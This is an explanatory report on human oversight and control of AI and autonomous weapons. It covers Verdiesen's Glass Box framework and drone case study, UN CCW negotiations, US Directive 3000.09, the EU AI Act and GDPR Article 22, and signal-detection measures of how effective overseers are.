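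Each step in the translation has the form "X counts as Y in context C". To a mortgage customer, using only the tax agency's information counts as respecting privacy, but it might not in a hospital. One value can also lead to several norms. For mortgages, fairness might mean that the bank and the customer share the risk acceptably, that customers in comparable situations get the same decision, or that the bank doesn't change its policy without warning.

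The second stage is observation. People or software check the system's inputs and outputs against the requirements, which is possible only if the requirements are precise enough to verify and easy enough to check. Some requirements take much more data to check than others. A bank can look at one application to see whether it granted a loan that its rules required, but it needs data on many customers to find out whether it treats similar ones alike. Aler Tubella and colleagues also warn that limits that are too rough may rule out a lot of acceptable behaviour, while limits that are too specific may keep the system from adapting.

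They write that if the inputs and outputs stay within the box, "we can guarantee that the system adheres to the value". But that guarantee depends on how well the value has been translated into requirements. A bank could satisfy its privacy requirement while its customers objected to any use of their tax data. An army might decide that firing only when the software is 99 per cent confident counts as sparing civilians. If the software is often wrong at that level of confidence, the weapon will stay inside the box and still kill civilians. The advantage of the method is that the army has to write its translation down, so others can see it and object.

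Verdiesen fits the two stages into her table. Interpretation takes place before deployment, with values in the governance layer, norms in the socio-technical layer and requirements in the technical layer. Observation takes place during deployment. She adds a third stage, review, after deployment, in which a forum questions those responsible. The forum's findings should change the norms for the next deployment.

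### Checking a surveillance drone

*Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) applies the method to an unarmed military drone that gathers intelligence. According to Verdiesen's thesis, the researchers chose this drone because some of them were uncomfortable working on an autonomous weapon.

The framework changes the Glass Box in one important way, by applying norms to the operators as well as to the machine. A norm may require people to check the weather, get approval for the flight or review the data afterwards. The drone itself remains a black box, because its manufacturer may keep the software secret and the people who oversee it may not have the training to understand the code.

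The drone has to respect three norms:

1. It must stay within its area of operation.
2. It must not cross a restricted operating zone.
3. It must avoid an electronic warfare threat, for instance a place where the enemy can jam its signals.

Each norm becomes a set of coordinates, and the drone must be able to plot its waypoints by satellite navigation. Before the flight, planners check that they have a map and that the weather is good enough for the camera. They then check that they know the boundaries of all three areas, and request any that are missing. Once these conditions are met, they calculate a flight path and ask for approval. If approval is refused, they must resolve the reason before continuing.

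After the drone lands, someone manually compares its flight with the three norms and with the planned path. Both comparisons are useful because a drone can leave its planned path without breaking any of the norms, and a badly planned path can lead a drone that follows it into the restricted zone. The results go into a debrief report.

Suppose the report shows that the drone cut across a corner of the restricted zone. The cause determines what should change before the next mission. If the planners had the wrong coordinates, they need to correct them. If the wind blew the drone off course, they could plan a wider margin around the zone. If the software routed the drone through the zone to shorten the trip, engineers must repair it or the commander must ground the drone. The flight path may not reveal the cause, so someone may have to examine the drone's internal systems, as investigators did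 after the Zaporizhzhia strike when they read the code in the drone's computer.

The check also depends on a trustworthy record. If the record comes from the drone's own satellite navigation, an enemy who deceives the navigation system will also corrupt the record. The drone might cross the restricted zone and return with a log showing that it stayed outside. An independent source, such as radar, would guard against this, but Verdiesen and colleagues do not include one in their example.

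### What the simulation demonstrated

Verdiesen and colleagues modelled these procedures as Coloured Petri Nets, a kind of diagram for describing processes in which several things happen at once. Places in the diagram stand for states, such as "map available", and tokens mark which states currently hold. Each event removes tokens from some places and adds tokens to others. The "colours" are data attached to the tokens. If the planners have no map, for example, the mission cannot proceed, and the process loops back to a request for one.

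The model draws on conversations with specialists at the Dutch defence ministry and on an American handbook for military drones. Running it showed that people can set criteria before a flight and check them afterwards through an orderly procedure, without having to understand the drone's software. The result is modest, and the researchers themselves call it a toy example, yet they write that it demonstrates that a process can be designed to "guarantee human oversight". The simulation cannot support that claim, because it contains no real drone and does not model tired officers who tick boxes without looking.

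A Petri net does allow a stronger test, because software can compute every state the model can reach and so show whether, for instance, a mission could ever take off without approval. In her thesis, Verdiesen names a program that could do this but leaves the analysis to others. She also suggests that a researcher, preferably one who had no part in the original work, ask drone specialists whether the model resembles what they do.

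The simulation leaves out the flight itself, on the assumption that nobody can contact the drone in the air. In the thesis, Verdiesen nevertheless places the check of the flight path in the column for the period during deployment, although it happens after the drone has landed. This fills the block in the diagram, but there is still no oversight during the flight.

Accountability raises a similar problem. Verdiesen applies her framework to the example by treating the drone as the actor, its flight path as the conduct and the debrief as the forum. But a machine cannot be an actor in Bovens's sense, so the actor should be someone like the mission planner or the commander who approved the flight. Otherwise the debrief is a technical inspection in which nobody has to answer for the result.

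### From a violation to a new rule

Verdiesen also works through a hypothetical violation by the armed road-clearing aircraft. It finds three people behind the rock, aiming weapons at the soldiers. Its facial recognition software identifies them as members of an opposing group with the required 99 per cent confidence, and the aircraft fires.

The defence ministry then reviews the strike and finds that the software's confidence was 100 per cent for two of the people but only 97 per cent for the third, an average of exactly 99. An outside auditing committee discovers that the technical requirement applied to the group's average when it should have applied to each individual. Engineers correct the requirement and modify the aircraft, which a weapon review committee examines before it flies again.

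The mistake occurred in translating a norm into a requirement, the step that the Glass Box is supposed to expose. The Glass Box did expose the mistake, but too late to help the third person. Testing the software on a mixed group before the mission could have revealed it earlier.

The reviewers in the example also do not ask whether the third person belonged to the group. They compare one of the software's numbers with another number, and neither measures how often the software is right when it reports 97 per cent confidence. Reviewers who looked only at such figures could fault a strike on three fighters and approve a strike on three shepherds whom the software had confidently misidentified.

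Verdiesen argues that lessons from a weapon's use should inform the stage before use, and bases the feedback process on a scheme that Gigler and colleagues developed from World Bank projects for collecting feedback from citizens. The scheme requires an organisation to define the purpose of the feedback, who takes part, the process, the tools and the wider environment. For weapons, the people who give feedback might be members of parliament, judges, auditors or a professional body within the defence ministry. Verdiesen excludes campaign groups and the public from this role because they have no formal power to judge or impose sanctions, but she wants representatives of such groups to sit on the committees that have this power.

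Someone must then act on the feedback, and she proposes giving this task to the committees that review weapons under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. States carry out these reviews when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, to check that it complies with their obligations under international law. At least nine countries had a review procedure in 2017, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the Netherlands, an advisory commission follows a three-step process in which a working group does the review.

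Verdiesen points out that few countries have a formal review mechanism and that those few organise it in different ways, so she recommends an international standard. She also wants autonomous weapons to be reviewed more often. That seems sensible, because a software update can change which targets a weapon attacks without changing its name or appearance.

A weapon review committee is well suited to correcting a faulty confidence threshold, but less suited to correcting mistakes in how the weapon is used. If the aircraft worked as intended but should never have guarded a road that shepherds use, the fault lies in the commander's decision or in the rules of engagement. A national committee also could not rewrite a UN mandate, so the evaluation of one mission would still not inform the mandate for the next.

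### What the experts preferred

Before values can be turned into norms, someone has to find out which values matter. Verdiesen and Dignum (2022), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, asked specialists to discuss the road-clearing aircraft. Of the 33 people they invited, 14 took part, across two online sessions. The 12 usable sets of answers came from researchers, policymakers, industry, the Dutch defence ministry and a non-governmental organisation.

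The participants ranked six options from most to least acceptable, discussed the values at stake, and ranked them again. This was the order each time:

| Option | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them | 1 | 1 |
| It recognises the weapons and asks permission to fire | 2 | 2 |
| It also identifies the people by their faces, with 99 per cent confidence, and asks permission | 3 | 3 |
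| It recognises the weapons and fires by itself | 4 | 5 |
| It also identifies the people by their faces, with 99 per cent confidence, and fires by itself | 5 | 4 |
| None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Only the fourth and fifth options changed places. Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options, but twelve people are too few to support this. If the two options had similar scores, one or two participants could have reversed them. Most participants said they had not changed their order or had not meant to. The study also had no comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion in between, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency in answering the same question twice. Verdiesen argues that a small group of experts is enough for a qualitative study, which is reasonable for collecting arguments but not for establishing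 that the discussion caused the swap.

The order of the options stayed the same, with the three that leave the decision to fire with a human ranked above the two in which the aircraft fires by itself. The participants also picked "meaningful human control" as a relevant value. The study was intended to supply values for oversight, but its participants preferred to keep human control. Although twelve specialists are too few to represent their professions, let alone the public, their answers do not support the idea that reviews could replace a human decision to fire.

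In the discussions, an expert in computer vision thought 99 per cent confidence too uncertain to rely on, while military participants without that expertise took the figure as a sign that the system was more reliable. Anyone who writes a confidence threshold into a weapon's requirements will face the same disagreement, and the outcome may depend on who takes part in the decision.

Participants also pointed out that the researchers' list of values left out distinction, the duty to tell fighters from civilians. This omission is a good reason to consult people before setting a weapon's norms. It also shows how much the result can depend on who draws up the list.

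### What remains untested

Verdiesen says she ran out of time to validate the framework formally, though she discussed it with academics, soldiers and people from industry, and published it in peer-reviewed journals. She applied it only to aircraft on tactical missions, and says operational or strategic cases might raise other problems.

None of these studies covered the whole process from a value to a check. The deliberation produced a list of values, but the researchers did not turn them into norms. The drone example skipped the values because it began with norms that the Dutch defence ministry already had. The step from values to norms therefore has the least evidence behind it, and it is also where the confidence threshold went wrong in Verdiesen's story.

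The three norms for the drone were also unusually easy to check. For example, reviewers can tell from a flight path whether the drone entered a restricted zone. To check whether an armed aircraft spared civilians, they must know who the dead were, and on a remote road in a war they may never find out. Verdiesen and colleagues leave privacy, human rights and "fuzzier norms" to future work, although these norms matter most for a weapon.

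Boshuijzen-van Burken discusses Verdiesen and Dignum's study alongside other proposals for value sensitive design, the practice of building moral values into a technology from the start. The article sets out strengths, weaknesses and open questions, and aims to prepare for the method's use when armed forces design and buy autonomous systems. The method would then be applied years before any mission, when changing a requirement is still fairly cheap.

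Some gaps during deployment may be easier to close than others. No procedure can give an operator control over a weapon that nobody can contact. But "deployment" can also refer to a mission lasting months and including hundreds of flights. The targeting process runs on that longer timescale, and independent monitoring could too. Inspectors with the authority to ground the aircraft might examine the flight records every week during the mission, and could act on a mistake long before an evaluation reached parliament.

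## How treaties, laws and military rules word the human role

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so no international rule obliges an army to let independent inspectors read its flight records. Governments have still written a good deal about what people must do, for both weapons and civilian AI. They variously ask for "control", "judgment", "oversight" and "intervention", and seldom define the word they choose. Readers can compare these texts by asking who must act, when, with what knowledge and power, and who can hold that person to account.

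### The UN expert group

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a Group of Governmental Experts until 2026 to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. The parties did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft and kept revising it. The December 2025 version, the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At the next session, in March 2026, the United States opposed the term "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care".

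In September the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed "control and human judgment" as a compromise. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one afternoon's debate, shows that delegates thought the order of the words mattered a great deal. Israel welcomed the change because it feared that people would read "human judgement and control" as a single idea and conclude that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Britain argued that armed forces rely on many kinds of control, only some of which are human. Pakistan objected that if only the judgement is expressly human, a reader may think that a machine can supply the control. Norway said that it had already made a major concession by accepting "human judgement and control".

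The delegates disagreed about whether a judgement before launch is enough. The draft by In den Bosch let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the expected effects that the attack would be lawful. Norway replied that this is only sometimes enough, because the law of war requires constant care and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore thought this impossible for air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds. Norway answered that nobody was asking for constant control, but that if the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, somebody must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment.

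Pakistan drew the clearest distinction between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is the ability to act. A commander can take great care over a weapon she cannot restrain.

Suppose she launches the road-clearing aircraft over an empty road, and an hour later a family of shepherds arrives. Under Israel's approach, the limits she set beforehand may be enough. Under Norway's, the shepherds' arrival calls for a new judgement. Since nobody could apply that judgement to the aircraft, she should not have sent it to a road where this might happen. The ICRC told the meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. That would allow her to launch if her limits on area and time kept shepherds out of danger, but they may not on this road.

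The drafts also listed practical measures. People would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and would keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. Only a human could change the mission parameters or authorise a change. The ICRC considered these measures a minimum for every autonomous weapon, but Israel and Canada regarded them as tools to use when circumstances suited. In den Bosch found wording that, as Norway noted with approval, made them neither mandatory nor optional. He had also dropped a limit on the number of engagements, which Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted back. For the road-clearing aircraft, that limit could matter more than any other. If the aircraft had to seek new authorisation after one strike, it could not mistakenly attack one group of shepherds and then two more without a human's approval.

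The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but Russia, the United States and others had weakened it. The report lost its references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to four qualities a weapon should have: predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Weeks earlier, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the paragraph containing those qualities essential. Commanders need predictability to anticipate a weapon's effects, and investigators need traceability to explain a strike. Some of the substance survived, since in den Bosch told a later meeting that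 people must be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

The report also settled, for now, which weapons the discussion is about. In a United Nations transcript from the last day, in den Bosch explains that whether a weapon is covered depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon is covered if personnel have specified only a class of targets and left it to find members of that class, but not if they have themselves determined the specific group of targets, such as one particular formation. This is close to the distinction Amoroso and Tamburrini draw between missiles fired at a chosen row of tanks and missiles that search a set area. Türkiye then stated for the record that it would join the consensus on the understanding that "control and human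 judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

### The vote and the Review Conference

On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. Such resolutions carry political weight but are not binding.

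In Geneva, supporters of new rules pointed to gaps in accountability. Existing law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, in den Bosch told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint. Panama argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime. Austria feared that without new rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way.

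The United States and Russia reply that existing law suffices. Russia also claims that these weapons can reduce the harm done in war, and wants each state to decide what form human control should take. But it called human control important for complying with the law. The opponents therefore accept that humans have a role but object to other states defining it. They also have military reasons to object. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'* observes that countries that already have the technology are reluctant to restrict it. China favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which commits it to very little.

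The Convention's Review Conference met from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted a result within a year. By September, 70 of the Convention's 128 parties had supported negotiations, but any one party can block a decision.

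The conference gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the group may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Campaigners quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) saw it as further delay. The decision obliges states to keep drafting but places no obligations on commanders.

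### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapon designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like the ICRC, the department counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it.

The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that the right level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the situation. It also said it preferred "judgment" to "control" because an operator who only presses a button to approve whatever strikes the machine recommends may control every function of the weapon but exercise hardly any judgment. This is a good objection to treating a button press as enough human involvement. It is a less persuasive argument for dropping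 control altogether, because an operator can also exercise judgment without having control. For example, an operator may recognize that the target is a shepherd but have no way to stop the missile.

The directive also requires some control. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions and show that it can complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or request further input from an operator. Operators must have training in what the weapon can and cannot do, an interface they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Those who authorise or operate it must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

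Senior officials must also review and approve most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks are exempt if they do not target people. This exemption could cover the gun on a frigate but not the road-clearing aircraft. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

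The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright. Its main safeguard is a decision by senior officials, who answer to the Secretary of Defense and, less directly, to Congress. Congress has since required the department to notify it of changes to the directive and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These reports give Congress an overview of the weapons in use but do not explain particular strikes.

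### What Washington and Beijing announced

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described their agreement on television the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said the two had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He later said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

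The second version is much narrower. A general who orders the army to clear the road has been involved in launching the operation, so whatever the aircraft then does behind the rock would be consistent with the agreement. Even the first version requires only that someone be "involved", and an operator who approves everything would meet that requirement.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a different account, reporting Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). "Under human control" is stronger than "involved", but the quoted remark is about AI in general and does not mention the military agreement that Bessent described. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government had explained how the agreement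 would work in practice or how anyone would monitor it.

Two years earlier, both governments had made a narrower commitment in official statements. When Xi met President Biden in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that they had agreed to keep any decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Because the commitment names the decision it covers, an outsider could at least say what would violate it.

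### The EU's AI Act, duty by duty

Civilian law is far more detailed. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess claims for public benefits or help the police. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

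The overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and to notice and deal with anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

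Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a clerk who signs off software's proposed decisions on benefit claims must have a system she can understand and overrule. The article does not require her to examine any particular claim, so the provider may have met its duty even if she signs every decision. It requires a human check only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may then act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

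Article 26 deals with the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, in this case the benefits office. It must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative, if it controls them;
- monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems to pose a risk, and report serious incidents;
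- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them, and tell workers before using one in their workplace.

The word "authority" makes it hard for an office to appoint a clerk who would get into trouble for disagreeing with the software. "Support" ought to include time, but the article sets no minimum, so an office that gives the clerk 15 seconds per claim could argue that it has complied. A regulator that disagrees can investigate. Fines for companies that breach these duties can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies. Another article gives people the right to an explanation of the system's role in many decisions that significantly affect them.

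None of this is in force yet. Amendments passed in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August that year to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The Act also exempts AI that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies it. EU law therefore doesn't require the road-clearing aircraft to have a stop button. If the police borrowed it to identify faces in a crowd, the exemption would no longer apply, and two people might have to confirm each match before anyone acted on it.

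### Decisions made solely by machine

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The usual example is a bank automatically refusing a loan. Under Article 22, this right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

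The article thus gives humans two roles. One is to take part before the decision, so that it is not "solely" automated. The other is to step in when a machine has already decided and the applicant objects, which is closer to redress than to prevention.

Europe's data protection authorities anticipated Wilson and colleagues' worry that an organisation might evade the rules by adding a clerk merely to sign the machine's decisions. The authorities' 2018 guidelines require meaningful rather than token involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. An agency that only supplies the score can therefore fall under Article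 22, even if a person at the bank makes the final decision.

### Where oversight and control meet

The five questions bring out differences that the headline words conceal:

| Text | Who must act | When | With what knowledge | With what power | Answerable to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN expert group's elements (2026, not binding) | Those who plan, order or carry out the attack | Before it; states dispute how far also during it | The anticipated effects | To limit targets, area and duration | Courts and commanders, under existing law |
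| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senior officials, commanders and operators | Before development, before fielding and in use | Test results; what the weapon can and cannot do | To refuse approval; to set limits; to switch functions off | Superiors; the department reports to Congress |
| US–China agreement, in Bessent's words (2026) | A human | Before a "major" operation | Not specified | To be "involved" | Nobody named |
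| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers, deployers and the overseers they appoint | In design and while the system is in use | Capacities, limits and automation bias | To disregard, override or stop | Regulators, who can fine the organisations |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that decides | Before the decision, or after an objection | Enough to reassess the case | To change the decision | Data protection authorities and courts |

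None of these texts treats reviewing a system's actions afterwards as a substitute for being able to influence them beforehand. The AI Act, which uses the word "oversight" most prominently, defines it largely through powers to override and stop the system, which Manheim and Homewood would call control. The Act therefore makes control part of oversight, and oversight is one of several requirements, alongside risk management, data quality and accuracy. This supports the broader reading of Verdiesen's proposal, in which oversight includes control, but it does not support replacing control with oversight.

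The Act's oversight is weaker than control in one respect, because it guarantees that someone can overrule the machine but doesn't require anyone to decide the individual case, except for face matches and the like. For weapons, this would roughly correspond to a human on the loop, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept only for defences against objects such as rockets.

In the weapons talks, states that want something looser than control have mostly asked for "judgment" rather than "oversight". A commander can exercise judgment entirely before launch, so the word suits governments that want weapons nobody has to supervise in flight. It also leaves out the part of oversight that Verdiesen cares about most, questioning by an independent body. The AI Act lets a regulator question a company about how it arranged its oversight, but neither the UN elements nor the American directive creates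 an independent body that could question a commander in the same way.

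## When oversight works and how to measure it

The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively", but it doesn't say how to tell whether they do. The EDPS calls oversight effective if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. Gaube and colleagues judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By either standard, an organisation that has appointed a trained overseer and given her a stop button still has to measure her effect on outcomes.

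### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim of reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to tell when to act and what would help.
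- **Self-control.** She can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, and gives other people's interests due weight.

Suppose the road-clearing aircraft has a working radio link, and its software has marked a shepherd as a threat. An operator who lacks only causal power recognises the shepherd and presses the abort button, but the button is broken. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a "pseudo-option". An option that works but is costly to use, such as a button that halts a whole production line, is still a real option.

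An operator who lacks only epistemic access has a working button and is willing to use it, but she cannot tell from her screen that the man is a shepherd.

Another operator sees that the man is a shepherd, knows that the button works, and wants to press it, but freezes. She lacks only self-control, like the agoraphobic man who cannot make himself run into the street. Sterz and colleagues take the self-control condition from Fischer and Ravizza's "guidance control". Boredom and exhaustion are more common causes of lost self-control, though they usually also reduce what an operator notices.

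The operator without fitting intentions knows she could save the shepherd by aborting the missile strike, but she lets it proceed because her commander counts aborted strikes against her.

Sterz and colleagues claim that the four conditions are jointly sufficient for effective oversight. They hold that the first three make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. The claim is close to true by definition, because the conditions require "sufficient" power and "sufficient" knowledge. If an operator fails to stop a bad strike, one can always say that her knowledge was insufficient. The conditions help explain why oversight failed, but they can't be used to predict how often it will fail. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given use requires.

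The conditions also describe individuals, and an arrangement can fail even if everyone in it seems to meet them. Gaube and colleagues examined the oversight of a hiring system and found that it had two official overseers, each of whom might leave the work to the other.

If Sterz and colleagues are right about responsibility, the operator with the broken button is not responsible for the shepherd's death, whatever her job title. People in her position may sense that they are not responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

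### Hits and false alarms

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose studying overseers with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is an error in the system's output. The overseer's hit rate is the share of wrong outputs she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she flags.

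Both rates depend on her sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones) and her threshold (how much evidence she needs before she flags an output). If she lowers her threshold, she catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. A clerk checks them all and reverses the decisions she thinks are mistaken. Her hit rate is 80 per cent, so she corrects 40 of the 50 wrong decisions. But her false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, so she also reverses 95 of the 950 correct ones. The office ends up with 105 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as without her. A second clerk with the same hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would reduce the errors to 29.

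| | No clerk | First clerk (10% false alarms) | Second clerk (2% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions missed | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 0 | 95 | 19 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 50 | 105 | 29 |

The general rule follows from comparing what the overseer saves with what she spoils. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, H her hit rate and F her false-alarm rate. Out of all outputs, she corrects a share of p × H and spoils a share of (1 − p) × F. Oversight therefore helps only if

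p × H × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × F × cost of a false alarm.

If both mistakes are equally bad, F must be below p × H ÷ (1 − p). For the benefits office, that limit is 0.05 × 0.8 ÷ 0.95, or about 4.2 per cent.

Missing an error and raising a false alarm are seldom equally bad. The first clerk would do more good than harm if leaving a wrong decision in place were more than about 2.4 times as bad as overturning a right one. In the aircraft example, an operator who misses an error lets a shepherd die, while one who raises a false alarm spares a fighter who may then attack the soldiers. Someone has to decide how these outcomes compare before anyone can say that an operator aborts too often.

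A false alarm also does less harm if it only leads to a second look. The first clerk flags 135 decisions, of which 40 are wrong. If a careful colleague re-examined all 135, the 95 false alarms would do little more than take up time.

Better software makes the requirement stricter. If only 1 per cent of the decisions were wrong, the break-even false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.8 per cent. The second clerk would then correct 8 wrong decisions and overturn about 20 right ones, so she would do more harm than good even though she was no worse at her job.

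A standard measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. The first clerk scores about 2.1 and the second about 2.9, so the second is better at telling errors from correct cases. If the first clerk merely became more reluctant to intervene, until her false-alarm rate was also 2 per cent, her hit rate would fall to about 53 per cent and about 43 errors would remain. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee other systems, makes the same point about accuracy scores, which can rise because the overseer has become either better at spotting the difference or more suspicious. These causes have opposite implications for design.

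*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to calculate the best threshold from the error rate, the sensitivity, and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the first clerk should flag only about 37 per cent of the wrong decisions, which would leave about 38 errors. A manager who looked only at her hit rate would think she had become careless. Her original threshold would be about right if a miss were 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

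### Testing an overseer

Counting overrides doesn't show any of this, because the first clerk reverses 135 decisions and the second 59, which makes the worse clerk look more vigilant. A clerk who reversed 135 decisions at random would have the same count as the first but end up with about 170 wrong decisions. Yet Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, found that developers of risk-assessment software cite overrides as a safeguard, and that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. He argues that if an agency doesn't trust its software without frequent overrides, it should improve the software or stop using it.

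To calculate the two rates, someone has to know which outputs were wrong, and in everyday work nobody does. One solution is for an examiner to take cases with established answers, insert known mistakes into some of them, and mix them all into the overseer's work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends this where natural errors are too rare to measure, and compares it to the simulated emergencies that nuclear reactor operators must handle to requalify. The organisation should specify beforehand which errors its staff must catch and by when. It should score false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise someone who flagged everything would get full marks.

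*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where information had been removed and not replaced with anything false. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the system that caught 71 may also have objected to many sound passages. No one knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

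Tests of human overseers have the same limits and some additional ones. Overseers may check more carefully if they know they are being tested, or if planted errors are much more common than real ones. Examiners also can't endanger a real civilian to test the operator of an armed aircraft, so they have to use a simulator, where the operator may be calmer or more careless than in a war.

A good score on planted errors shows that an overseer can detect mistakes, but not that an office gets better results from pairing her with the software than from another arrangement. Showing that requires comparison groups. An office could randomly assign claims to the software alone, to clerks alone, and to clerks who check the software, then have an independent panel decide the correct answer for a sample of claims from each group. The most demanding standard in Gaube and colleagues' framework is that the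 person and the system together do better than either does alone.

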